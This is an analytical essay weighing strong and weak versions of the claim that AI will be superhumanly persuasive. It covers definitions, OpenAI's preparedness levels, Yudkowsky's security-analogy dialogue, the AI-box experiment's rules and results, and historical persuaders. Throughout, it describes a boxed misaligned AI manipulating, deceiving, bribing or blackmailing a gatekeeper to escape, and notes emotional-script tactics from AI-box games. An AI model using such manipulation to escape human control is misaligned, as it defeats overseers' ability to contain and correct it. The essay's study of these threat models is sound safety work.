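# Strong and weak versions of the claim that AI will be superhumanly persuasive

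## What the strong and weak claims say

Superpersuasion is the hypothesised ability of an AI to change what people believe or do more effectively than any human can. It matters because many arguments about AI catastrophe include a step at which a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject, needs a person to do something for it. Some people use the term to mean that a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, could talk almost anyone into almost anything, which they sometimes call mind-hacking. Others mean only that AI will persuade better than the best human persuaders.

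For example, an engineer might run a powerful AI on a computer with no network connection, under a rule never to connect it. The AI can exchange text with her, and it asks her to connect the machine to the internet. She is a gatekeeper, a person whose consent an AI needs before it gains access or freedom to act. On the strong claim, the AI would persuade her, and would persuade nearly any other engineer in her position. On the weak claim, the AI is more likely to succeed than the most gifted human negotiator would be in its place, but she may still be very likely to refuse, because she likes her job or dislikes pressure. On a third, low-ceiling view, nothing can persuade much better than skilled humans already do, so the AI would do about as well as the negotiator.

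### What counts as persuasion

The AI might get the engineer to give in by offering a sound argument, inventing a hospital patient whose life depends on the connection, paying her, or threatening to publish her private messages. Which of these count as persuasion is partly a matter of definition, and the meaning of the strong claim depends on the definition chosen.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as any way of changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through the target's own thinking and decision-making, in a way the target could in principle resist. It can be open, as in rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, or covert, as in manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. Deception is manipulation through false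 beliefs. Persuasion therefore includes lying but not coercion.

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and manipulation is the kind that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Other authors use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen prefer the wider usage because a person or an AI told to change someone's mind will probably mix honest and dishonest methods, and because there may be no sharp line between them. For example, an advocate who states only true facts, but picks them carefully, is hard to classify. The wider usage also suits the case of the engineer, since the outcome is the same if the gatekeeper opens the door because of a lie.

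Bribery and blackmail are harder to classify because both are delivered as messages. A reasonable test is whether the AI needs anything besides the messages. A bribe requires money, and blackmail requires a damaging secret and some way to release it. An AI that has these things has changed the target's situation, and even a person with flawless judgement might well give in. By this test, real bribes and blackmail are not persuasion, but a promise of money the AI doesn't have is a lie, which does count as persuasion. Some cases are still unclear. For example, an AI that truthfully offers to design a treatment for the engineer's sick child is both making an honest argument and proposing a trade.

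Many people define persuasion more broadly, to include influence that doesn't require an AI to be brilliant at talking. In the discussion of *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that an AI can get people to do something without convincing them that it is good. That participant counts leverage over people's secrets and fears as persuasion, and so considers it trivial that AI will become vastly superhuman at it. A participant in the discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* attributes most of the AI's influence to the trust it has earned by being useful and to its control over what people get to know.

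Some disagreements disappear once the parties notice this. One forum commenter believed for a year and a half that superpersuasion made no sense unless it meant hypnosis and drugs. The commenter had been imagining an ordinary conversation that ends with one magically agreeing with the AI, and dropped the objection when a friend explained that the term also covered blackmail, bribery and deception. But a believer in superpersuasion replied that he did mean ordinary conversation, because effective salespeople and cult leaders already produce that kind of agreement some of the time. So the wider definition settles whether an AI with money, secrets and drugs could get people to obey it, which few would dispute anyway, but not whether conversation alone would be enough.

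### The claims with their quantifiers

The quantifiers "almost anyone" and "almost anything" are clearer in formal notation. Let C(*p*, *r*, *s*) be the probability that person *p* complies with request *r* under strategy *s*, where a strategy is a plan for what to say and how to respond to each reply.

The **strong claim** is that for nearly every person *p* and nearly every request *r*, the AI can find a strategy *s* for which C(*p*, *r*, *s*) is close to 1.

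The strategy comes after the person and the request in that sentence, so it may differ from case to case, and no single phrase has to work on everyone. The words "can find" require that the strategy be discoverable. A sequence of sentences that would make the engineer connect the machine may exist even if no mind could work it out from what that mind can observe of her, so an argument that such a sequence exists supports only a weaker claim. "Nearly every request" has to include unwelcome ones, since anyone can persuade her of something she readily accepts, such as that two and two make four.

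The **weak claim** is that the AI changes belief or behaviour more than the best human persuader does, on average across people and requests. Under this claim, there are still many combinations of person and request for which the AI can find no strategy that makes compliance nearly certain.

To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 engineers each get the request once. Without any persuasion, 5 connect the machine. The best human negotiator gets 40 to do it, and the AI gets 60. The AI therefore adds 55 engineers to the number who would have connected it anyway, while the human adds 35. That is a large advantage by any ordinary standard, but 940 machines still stay offline. For the strong claim to hold for this request, about 990 engineers would have to connect the machine when the AI asks.

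An AI that met the strong claim would also beat the best human on average, so both camps accept the comparative half of the weak claim and disagree only about the limit. Experiments in which AI systems beat expert human persuaders, such as those that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, therefore bear mainly on the low-ceiling view. The word "superpersuasion" does not reliably distinguish the strong claim from the weak one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, used it in a headline about the same experiments, where it can only mean the comparative half.

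"The best human" hides an ambiguity too. It could mean the one person with the highest average over all targets, or it could mean, for each target, whichever human would do best with that particular target. In symbols, with E(*h*, *p*) for the effect of human *h* on person *p*:

max over *h* of [average over *p* of E(*h*, *p*)] ≤ average over *p* of [max over *h* of E(*h*, *p*)]

The right-hand side is usually larger, because different people persuade different listeners. An AI that only imitated the most persuasive human for each target would therefore outdo every individual human on average, even though, for each target, some human could have done the same. That is superhuman in a valid sense, but it is hardly what people mean by mind-hacking.

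### Who, and how far

Averages also hide how an effect is distributed across people. If an AI raises average agreement by 10 points on a 100-point scale, it may have moved everyone by 10 points, or moved one person in ten by 100 points and the rest not at all. This difference matters when an AI is trying to get someone to connect a cable for it, so it makes sense to separate whom the AI can move from how far it can move them.

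| | To almost anything | Only to some things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Almost anyone** | Strong claim | Intermediate claim |
| **Only some people** | Intermediate claim | Weak claim; low-ceiling view; human persuaders today |

The weak claim and the low-ceiling view are in the same corner of the grid because both limits exist under each view. They differ on how an AI compares with humans, which the grid does not show.

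Under "almost anyone, but only to some things", the AI could get nearly any engineer to describe the building or run a harmless-looking program, but hardly any to connect the machine. Under "only some people, but to almost anything", most engineers would refuse every serious request and a few would do whatever the AI asked. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, defends a version of the second claim. It cites people with what is now called AI psychosis, who act on behalf of a chatbot in ways at odds with their earlier behavior, sometimes wrecking their own lives. The essay grants that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will reach more ordinary ones. That prediction needs evidence, because existing cases show that some people can be persuaded to do almost anything but give little indication of how many.

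OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the clearest institutional statement near the top row in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated models' persuasive ability on four levels. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one matched typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could get "almost anyone" to act on a belief that runs counter to their own interests.

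That last definition requires that almost anyone could be persuaded to act against their interest, but it doesn't specify how serious the act must be, so it could cover anything from an unwise purchase to treason. The company's stated rationale mentions controlling nation-states and extracting secrets, which suggests it means serious acts. If so, the critical level is close to the strong claim. A model somewhat better than the most effective human campaigners would pass "high" but could fall far short of "critical", so the weak claim could come true without the scale showing it.

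OpenAI replaced this document with *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Goldman and Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk and that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. One objector, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that no such response could cope with a model at the old critical level. If he is right, removing the category makes sense for the lower level but not for the critical one, so a company that thinks the critical level is impossible should say so.

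### Conditions a claim has to fix

A claim's position on the grid still leaves much of its meaning unspecified. "The AI could persuade her" might mean with a single message or over a year of daily conversation, and people who agree about one can disagree about the other.

The AI may communicate through text alone, or also through voice, images and video. Commenters on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked why anyone would assume an AI would be limited to words, and pointed out that it could also recruit a charismatic human to speak for it. The AI would persuade the recruit by communicating, but the recruit could then persuade others in person, so whether this is still "communication alone" depends on whether the recruit's part is included.

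Time matters at least as much. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but ten words is very few, and suicide is about as extreme a request as an AI could make. His example rules out an AI that can instantly persuade anyone to do anything, but it doesn't show what an AI could persuade a lonely person to do over six months.

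A small ability to persuade can become a large one if the AI can make many attempts. If an AI succeeds with 1 target in 100, and can approach 300 unconnected people who would each do equally well, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one engineer can connect the machine, the chance is 1%. Asking her 300 times would not raise it to 95%, because she remembers the earlier attempts and may have told her colleagues. So the ability to persuade "only some people, but to almost anything" is frightening only if the AI can choose its targets.

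The AI's knowledge of its target can range from nothing, to everything she has posted online, to a detailed model of her brain. Defenders of the strong claim tend to picture an AI with something close to the brain model, while most doubters picture one chatting with a stranger online.

How long the effect lasts also matters. A change of mind that fades by evening is enough for an AI that needs ten minutes of network access, but useless to a political party that needs votes in November. In this respect, a single irreversible act is easier to obtain than loyalty, although the target may guard against such a request more carefully.

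### A ladder of persuasive ability

Another forum essay ranks the possibilities from AI that is less persuasive than people to AI that has total control over their behaviour. The essay does not use the grid, so filling in the right-hand column below required some judgement.

| Rung | What the AI could do | Place on the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman | Some people, some things |
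| Ordinary human | Match someone in your life who really wants something, or the best salesman at a car dealership | Some people, some things |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give followers entirely new goals | Some people, almost anything |
| Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, with a separate approach to each | Many more people, almost anything |
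| Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Almost anyone, some things |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a person do anything the body is capable of | Almost anyone, anything |

The author believes that AI has already reached the bottom rung, and would be surprised if anything above the super-personalised leader were possible. The charismatic leader belongs in the "some people" row because even famous cases depended on who was listening. Rasputin's hold over the Russian court owed much to a frightened mother with a haemophiliac son, and others who were less impressed by him eventually murdered him. The super-personalised leader need not be any more persuasive than a charismatic leader in a single conversation. Its advantage comes from holding very many conversations and steering them all towards one goal. The author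 leaves open how many people it would reach, and an AI at this rung could fall well short of persuading "almost anyone".

The placement of "truly hypnotic" is the least certain. If the AI's methods resemble human hypnosis, which seems to need a suggestible and willing subject, it belongs lower, with ordinary persuasion.

The top rung goes further than the strong claim. The author's example is a noise like a dial-up modem that makes your arm move an inch to the left. An AI that could do this would not be persuading anyone in Jones and Bergen's sense, since the target decides nothing and has no chance to resist. The strong claim is only that the engineer, having read what the AI wrote, decides to connect the machine. No rung matches this claim. It falls between "truly hypnotic", which explicitly excludes getting people to do just anything, and the top rung. So a reader who rejects the top rung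 as absurd has not yet considered the strong claim.

### Accusations of switching claims

Each side accuses the other of exploiting this looseness. The usual name for this tactic is a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge has passed.

Believers complain that critics refute a claim hardly anyone makes, that an AI could talk literally anyone into anything. The believer who answered the forum commenter said he had met this argument a few times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, adds that critics only count success if the AI can do it cold, in one shot, to everyone and with only text. The complaint is fair when a critic names one thing he would never do, because that refutes the universal claim but not the claim that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Even Eliezer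 Yudkowsky's argument that human brains are wretchedly insecure software, which comes closest to the universal claim, doesn't depend on the AI succeeding in every case. But the "almost" version is still an enormous claim, and a critic can refute it by showing that whole classes of people or requests are out of reach.

The matching complaint is that believers talk as if AI could do anything but, when challenged, claim only that it would be rather better than people. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a commentator called Adi makes this complaint about superintelligence in general. Adi says that one definition of the word includes omnipotence, another describes where current research might lead, and people in AI safety switch between the two. Mowshowitz replies that this does happen but is rare, and that he more often sees people make the reverse mistake of arguing that a superintelligence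 must be a more or less normal technology because it would not be omnipotent. Adi agrees that this is equally wrong.

Mowshowitz's essay shows how quickly an argument about persuasion can move from the weak claim to the strong one. He defends the comparative half of the weak claim, the forecast that AI will do considerably better than any human who has similar tools, and remarks that this "just isn't much of a threshold". A little later he considers whether a superpersuasive AI could get a high-speed railway from San Francisco to Los Angeles finished within ten years for under $50 billion, using existing construction technology. The policy writer Dean Ball had answered no. Mowshowitz answers that a sufficiently persuasive AI essentially could, though it would incidentally take over at least the government of California. He is open about the word "sufficiently", but his answer depends almost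 entirely on it. His reasons for the forecast, such as faster thinking and the combined skills of many humans, do not establish whether any AI could be persuasive enough to take over California by talking.

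## The case that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything

People who hold the strong claim usually imagine a mind that studies the engineer guarding it the way a hacker studies a computer, looking for any input that will produce the output it wants, rather than a better negotiator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for more than two decades, already held this view in 2002. In a short dialogue he wrote that year, one speaker says that an AI which thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was a "very strong claim".

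### The argument from computer security

Yudkowsky sets out his reasoning in a quiz-show dialogue that he drafted for a book in 2024 but left out. The host asks two contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, whether a superintelligence could do various things that sound impossible. Soberskeptic keeps answering no, and the host keeps replying that somebody has already done it.

For example, human researchers have found a way to steal a device's secret encryption key without the help of a superintelligence, by pointing a video camera at its power light. Encryption draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the key, so the light flickers very faintly. A camera records only about 60 frames a second, but its sensor scans each frame bit by bit, so an attacker can use it to measure a single light far more often. The researchers used an iPhone to recover a 378-bit key from a Samsung phone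 by filming the power light on a pair of speakers plugged into the same USB hub.

Another question is about a program mathematically proven never to write to a certain part of memory. The proof assumes that the transistors behave normally, but an attack called Rowhammer breaks that assumption by accessing some memory cells in a pattern that electrically disturbs their neighbours and flips the bits stored there. The host also asks whether removing a computer's wireless chip, ports and speakers would stop it from communicating. It wouldn't, because researchers have made ordinary memory accesses emit radio signals on mobile phone frequencies.

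Oldhand thinks some things are impossible even for a superintelligence, such as travelling much faster than light, because our best physics forbids it and we would expect to see signs of aliens if it were possible. But he thinks that not seeing how something could be done is poor evidence that it's impossible, unless a well-tested theory or an observation supports the doubt.

The last question is what a superintelligence could do to a human mind by talking. Soberskeptic admits that con artists and prophets achieve a lot, but sees no evidence that any mind could do much better. Oldhand replies that this is the wrong comparison. A security expert would see the brain as a system of parts and ask which rules it never breaks, whatever input it receives. Oldhand tries out some candidates, such as never accepting an invalid argument and never getting into a self-destructive state, but human brains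 break these rules all the time, even without a superintelligence.

An attacker facing such a system would search it for weaknesses. Oldhand imagines a superintelligence that has a detailed model of the target's brain and can examine far more possible conversations than the target could ever think of. In the notation used earlier, it would search for a strategy *s* that makes C(*p*, *r*, *s*) high, and honest argument would be only one of many kinds of strategy.

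Soberskeptic answers that people are ornery and can always refuse. Oldhand treats this as another trait an attacker can plan around. Someone proud of his stubbornness might conclude that nothing the AI says could move him, so he can safely talk to it for as long as he likes. He would feel he had won the argument while holding exactly the belief the AI was steering him toward. Soberskeptic then adopts this belief and insists that he reached it on his own.

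### What the argument leaves out

The security examples do weaken the most common objection to the strong claim, which is that people can't think of any argument that would convince them. In an earlier essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky argues that this only shows they haven't found such an argument yet, and one may still exist.

But this doesn't make the feat likely. Suppose someone gives a feat a probability of 1 in 1,000 because he can't see how anyone would do it, and then learns that judgements like his are wrong one time in five. He should raise his estimate to about 20%, which is far higher but still means the feat is improbable. We also can't learn from the quiz how often such judgements are wrong, because Yudkowsky picked most of its questions from cases where someone succeeded. A quiz about things that hackers have tried and failed to do would make the same judgements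 look reliable.

The camera attack worked only when the device used its key continuously for about an hour, and the radio attack worked only with a hacked phone nearby. Oldhand puts the chance that a superintelligence could read the key from a randomly selected device at only 10%. If people resemble devices in this respect, the analogy supports the bottom row of the grid, in which only some people can be persuaded.

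The camera attack also avoids the encryption rather than breaking it. Someone trying to get the key can use any available route, and so can an AI trying to escape. It could ignore the engineer and trick her colleague. The strong claim is much more demanding, because it requires the AI to succeed even when it can't choose the person or the request.

The missing premise is that words can steer nearly everyone to nearly any action, and that the AI could find those words from what it can observe. Having some weakness isn't enough, because a weakness might allow only limited influence. Small flaws in computers often do lead to total control, because a computer has a level of access that controls everything else, and a flipped bit can give it to an attacker. In a 2002 message, Yudkowsky wrote, perhaps jokingly, that he didn't want anyone else to know the "human root password". The strong claim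 would be plausible if people had something like a root password, but the only reason the dialogue gives to think they do is the comparison with computers.

Oldhand finally asks whether a superintelligence would really conclude that it couldn't get a given brain to do anything useful. It probably wouldn't, but "anything useful" covers far less than "almost anything". So his argument, if it succeeds as stated, supports only the intermediate claim that an AI could talk almost anyone into some things. A believer in the strong claim could reply that small concessions add up, since an engineer who agrees to keep talking today may agree to something bigger next week. This does happen to people, but she could also give way on every small point and still keep one rule about the network cable. The believer has to show that she would eventually give up that rule too.

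A superintelligence would also have to find the right words. Soberskeptic suggests that a secret series of words might work on a particular person, but that even a superintelligence couldn't figure it out from a social media profile. Oldhand replies that superintelligences would go far beyond what clever humans have done, but this doesn't address the objection that the AI would lack information, not intelligence. A security researcher can buy the same model of phone as the target's, attack it a thousand times and restart it after each failure, but an AI can't get a copy of the person it wants to persuade. The best reply is that it could learn from millions of other people, and that people are alike enough for much of this to carry over. How much carries over is an empirical question, which Oldhand skips by assuming that the AI has a detailed model of the target's brain from the start.

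### The version in the book

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, they argue that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them. They also argue that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. The extra thinking time would help with the search that Oldhand describes, but it wouldn't by itself provide more information about the target.

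The catastrophe Yudkowsky and Soares imagine requires less persuasive power than the strong claim does. Their fictional AI, Sable, starts cults whose members happily serve it and pays organised criminals to help it. It also builds a weapons laboratory in a barn with money from a man it has manipulated through gambling wins. Sable can choose whom it approaches and gets much of its help through money, so the story fits the intermediate claim that an AI could persuade only some people, but could persuade them to do almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI could escape in other ways, such as by copying itself, and their best guess is that it would attack with technology we didn't think was possible, so they could be wrong about mind-hacking and still be right about the danger.

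### How the AI-box experiment works

Near the end of the quiz-show dialogue, Oldhand describes a test for a man who is sure that no AI could talk him into connecting it to the internet. The man would chat with a human playing the AI. Yudkowsky had run this test in 2002, and supporters of the strong claim still cite it.

People kept telling Yudkowsky that developers could seal an AI inside a computer and let it communicate only by text. When he said that it would talk its way out, they replied that they couldn't imagine anything it could say that would convince them to release it. So he offered to play the AI himself in a private chat channel, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 if he failed to get out. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in the mailing-list thread *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that he wanted to show these people they were wrong about what could convince them. He didn't intend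 it as a fair game. He wrote in another message that if the AI player had no chance, that would have been a legitimate answer to the question of whether an AI could talk its way out.

The first two games had only two agreed rules, a minimum of two hours and secrecy about what went on. He then wrote a fuller protocol for later players, and stated that he had already kept to its restrictions on the AI player. The main rules are:

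- The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer bribes or make threats in real life.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the minimum time, but may resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character.
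- The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say that here is one, and the cure is real within the game.
- The gatekeeper has both the sole power and the right to release the AI, and may not consult real friends.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both consent.

The two hours are a minimum, though people often describe them as a limit on the AI player. The game can continue for as long as the gatekeeper will keep talking, and some games have lasted four or five hours.

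### The results

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. Nathan Russell released him in March for a stake of $10, and David McFadzean released him in July for $20. People then offered him thousands of dollars to play. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he played three more games on those terms, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

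Others tried to repeat his success. The most persistent was Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who lost his first game as the AI and beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic seven months later. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes that game, and the other win in the title was one he played as gatekeeper. Before playing SoundLogic, he had changed the rules so that gatekeepers could no longer type "k" after every message or browse Facebook during the game. He prepared a script and relied mainly on emotional trickery. He doesn't believe any easy trigger works on everyone, but he thinks each person may have a difficult one specific to them. The strong claim likewise allows the strategy to depend on the person.

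Tuxedage then lost two games for higher stakes. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if they had lost. Tuxedage had put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%, while the gatekeepers had put them at 2% and below 1%. Both gatekeepers said they had come close to giving in, and guessed that he would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. One of them had worked out from earlier posts that Tuxedage depended on scripts, and had then prepared deceptive tactics of his own. Tuxedage later reported another win and said his record was now three wins and three losses. That total seems to include his game as gatekeeper, so his record as the AI is probably two wins and three losses.

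*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) finally made the logs of a game public. Pinkgothic won as the AI despite expecting to lose, and the gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 0%. More recently, in datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a software engineer describes being certain of winning, then losing to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, another player reports losing as the AI to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

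| AI player | Gatekeeper released the AI | Gatekeeper held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | 3 | 2 |
| Tuxedage | 2 | 3 |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 0 |
| Ra | 1 | 0 |
| Fjoelsvider (against Tuxedage) | 0 | 1 |
| Anonymous forum member | 0 | 1 |

These add up to seven wins for each side, but that doesn't mean an AI player wins half the time. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that many games had been played, but he knew of no AI player except Yudkowsky and himself who had won. A commenter on datawitch's post pointed out that gatekeepers who win easily don't usually bother to report it, and gave his own win as an example. There are also rumours of other AI wins. A gaming-forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment* mentions that someone else apparently won as the AI in 2002, and one LessWrong member vaguely remembers a series of games in which all but one of the gatekeepers gave in.

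### Whether the games are good evidence

The most common complaint is that nobody can see what happened. The gatekeepers might have taken a bribe, or agreed to lose because a win for the AI would draw attention to the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because he thinks readers would say that they wouldn't have fallen for that. They could be wrong, since the AI player might have tried a different approach on them, but they could also be right if the gatekeeper gave in too easily, and nobody can tell which without the transcript. Third parties have read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players followed the rules, which makes outright fraud unlikely in those games but doesn't show how hard the players tried.

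The published game avoids this problem and makes the result look less mysterious. The AI player played a friendly AI that wanted to help mankind and desperately wanted to be free. The gatekeeper played the head of the project, who didn't know whether the AI was friendly. One reader commented that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did if he were worried about an unfriendly AI. He still found the game convincing, because he thought somebody would release any AI that seemed sentient and not obviously evil. His conclusion is about what some people would do, so it doesn't support the claim about "almost anyone".

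The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky played only against people who wanted to use a box to contain a superhuman AI and couldn't imagine how it might persuade them. That was reasonable, since he wanted to refute their claim, but such people may be easier to beat than average because they haven't prepared for the possibility of losing.

Money seems to matter too. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage won all three of their games for stakes of $40 or less, but only one of five for hundreds or thousands of dollars. (These counts leave out Tuxedage's first loss and his last win. The last win may be an exception, because he had announced a price of $3,000 for future games, plus $3,000 if he won.) The one high-stakes win is doubtful evidence, because the gatekeeper, the researcher Carl Shulman, said he had tried to be indifferent to the money so he could see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky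 couldn't beat anyone with a real motive to win. Some of datawitch's readers were just as confident, and two offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could get them to release the AI. At those odds, an AI player with a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning (about 9%) should accept.

Defenders reply that a bet distorts the game. A real gatekeeper who became convinced that release was best for the world would have no reason left to refuse, but a player with $5,000 at stake still would. A game without a bet is more realistic in this respect, provided that the player takes the story seriously. But a real gatekeeper would also fear letting out something that could kill everyone. A story told in a chat window is unlikely to reproduce that fear, though a large bet at least gives the player something to lose.

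The rules give the AI player an important advantage, which is control over the facts. Alexei, one of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, had insisted on deciding the facts himself and believed he would have lost otherwise. A contributor to the thread *About the AI box experiment* suggested that the AI player could announce a text that fires exactly the right neurons to convince the gatekeeper. That wouldn't be enough to win, since the gatekeeper must choose to release the AI and is free not to care about anything in the story. The ban on outside advice is a more serious problem. A commenter on the frustrated player's post said he would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and asking some other smart people, but in the game the AI player can declare that the night has passed.

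Gatekeepers also know that they are talking to a human and that typing the words will harm nobody. But the AI player has handicaps too, as datawitch replies. That player isn't superintelligent and usually has only a few hours, while a real gatekeeper might have to hold out every working day for years. Both points are correct, but they don't cancel out. A superintelligence would be far more capable than Ra, a real gatekeeper would have far more reason to refuse, and the game measures neither difference.

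Prisons offer a comparison with real stakes. Prisoners have years to talk to their guards and every reason to try, yet they rarely talk their way out. One of datawitch's readers objected that prisoners do escape, both from hospital escorts and from prisons, but gave no example of one who did so by persuading a guard. A better reply is that prisoners have only human abilities, so we can't infer from their failures what a superintelligence could do. A single guard also doesn't usually have both the power and the right to release someone. Yudkowsky suggested a test in which the AI would have to convince every member of a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run it himself.

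The games can support only the claim that some people could be persuaded to release an AI. If a human can sometimes talk a forewarned person into doing so, even in a game, then a sealed computer with one guard is less safe than it sounds. This supports the bottom row of the grid, where an AI can move only some people. It doesn't settle which column applies, because typing a phrase in a game is much less serious than the act it stands for. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

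## The case for a reliable but bounded advantage

Someone who doubts that people have anything like a root password can still accept the weak claim that AI will out-persuade the best humans within limits. In June 2026, Clark reported that AI had already out-persuaded expert humans in text conversation experiments. Beyond these experiments, people who hold this view point to things an AI could do that no single human can, each with a built-in limit.

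### Combining the talents of many persuaders

One forum member who believes in superpersuasion argues that most people are susceptible to someone, even though any single persuader may fail with most people. For example, a pensioner who hangs up on every salesman may give her savings to a preacher, while her grandson ignores the preacher but does whatever a fitness influencer tells him. The forum member concludes that a system with all of those persuaders' skills would succeed most of the time.

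For example, suppose four persuaders each suit a different quarter of the public. Each persuades 40% of their own quarter and 10% of everyone else. Alone, each would persuade 17.5% of the public. A system that always used the best-suited persuader's approach would persuade 40%, but better matching wouldn't help it persuade the other 60%. So the argument supports the weak claim, but "most of the time" follows only if the best-suited human succeeds with most people.

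The system also has to work out which approach suits each person. If it chose at random, it would be back at 17.5%, and if it chose correctly half the time, it would reach 25%. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests simulating the target and testing arguments on the simulation, or recording which arguments work on which kinds of people. The second method is much easier than modelling an individual brain because it needs only a large number of past conversations.

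Some talents may not transfer to an AI at all. Another commenter on the essay gives the examples of Charles Manson, who controlled his cult partly through drugs and power games, and Daryl Davis, a Black musician who befriended Ku Klux Klan members and got people to leave the group. A machine using Davis's words probably wouldn't have had the same effect. The commenter points out that the words that work for a big, scary-looking man differ from those that work for a small child, or for something people take to be an AI. A system that learned from what persuaders say wouldn't acquire their bodies, reputations or friendships, so it might fall well short of 40%.

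An AI could improve on the people it imitates. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, describes a "persuasion monster" that starts by imitating the best human persuaders, then adds the ability to read every signal correctly, unlimited time to think, wide knowledge, and freedom from stupid or emotional mistakes. It could also search through possible conversations with simulated humans, much as a chess program searches through moves. Such an AI might well persuade 50% of people where the best-suited human persuades 40%, but his list gives no basis for expecting 50% rather than 41% or 95%. Mowshowitz was arguing against the low-ceiling view, and any substantial improvement is enough for that purpose.

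### The most influential people in history

A commenter on the same post quotes an exchange between two bloggers, nostalgebraist and Scott Alexander, about how far an AI could surpass the best human persuaders. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who normally dislike cults.

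Alexander replied that the burden of proof is on whoever thinks that something can't go beyond the most extreme level observed so far. Socrates might have concluded that it can't get colder than about 40°F, because it rarely did in Athens. There is a lowest possible temperature, but scientists found it through careful experiment and theory, and it is far below anything Socrates felt.

He is right that a record isn't automatically a limit. But nobody in Athens was trying to make the air colder, while many would-be prophets and politicians have tried as hard as they could to win followers. If none of them got past a certain point, that is some evidence of a limit, though perhaps only a limit on humans, since each of them had one body and one lifetime.

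Alexander also denied that Hubbard holds the record, because we stop calling people cult leaders once they become successful enough. Hitler had no wealth or position when he joined a party of 55 members, and by Alexander's account he was dictator of Germany about ten years later (it took a little over thirteen). Alexander placed Muhammad above Hitler. He called Muhammad a genius at creating movements, without accusing him of manipulation. Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting his family and friends, had to leave his city, won over another, and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander concluded that we should worry about the level above Muhammad.

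The usual reply is that such leaders owed much to circumstance. Alexander anticipated this and answered that racism and discontent have existed everywhere, but there has been only one Hitler. There could also have been only one if his rise required a rare combination of events, so this doesn't show whether he succeeded through talent or luck. A better test is whether the same person can rise repeatedly in different political settings, and one forum sceptic says there are no good examples of this.

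We also remember only the people who succeeded. If 10,000 people try to found a mass movement, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding by luck alone, about ten will succeed, and biographers will probably describe all ten as uncannily gifted. How people responded to Hitler in person, before he was powerful, is better evidence of skill. Alexander mentions early party members who remarked that everyone Hitler talked to started agreeing with him, and opponents who went to a speech out of curiosity and left as followers. These stories suggest unusual talent, but people who left a speech unimpressed had much less reason to tell anyone about it.

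Even the most successful leaders persuaded only part of their audience. Hitler's party won 37% of the vote in July 1932, its best result in a free election, and he became chancellor because the president appointed him. Alexander cites an estimate that 90% of Germans approved of him during the war, but by then he controlled the press and the police. Muhammad's followers won much of their territory with armies. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that converts are hard to get, because adults already have beliefs that resist replacement, and that religions have grown mostly in other ways, such as high birth rates and conquest. So history gives little support to the idea that a leader could convert everyone, but it does show that a leader can gain enormous power without doing so.

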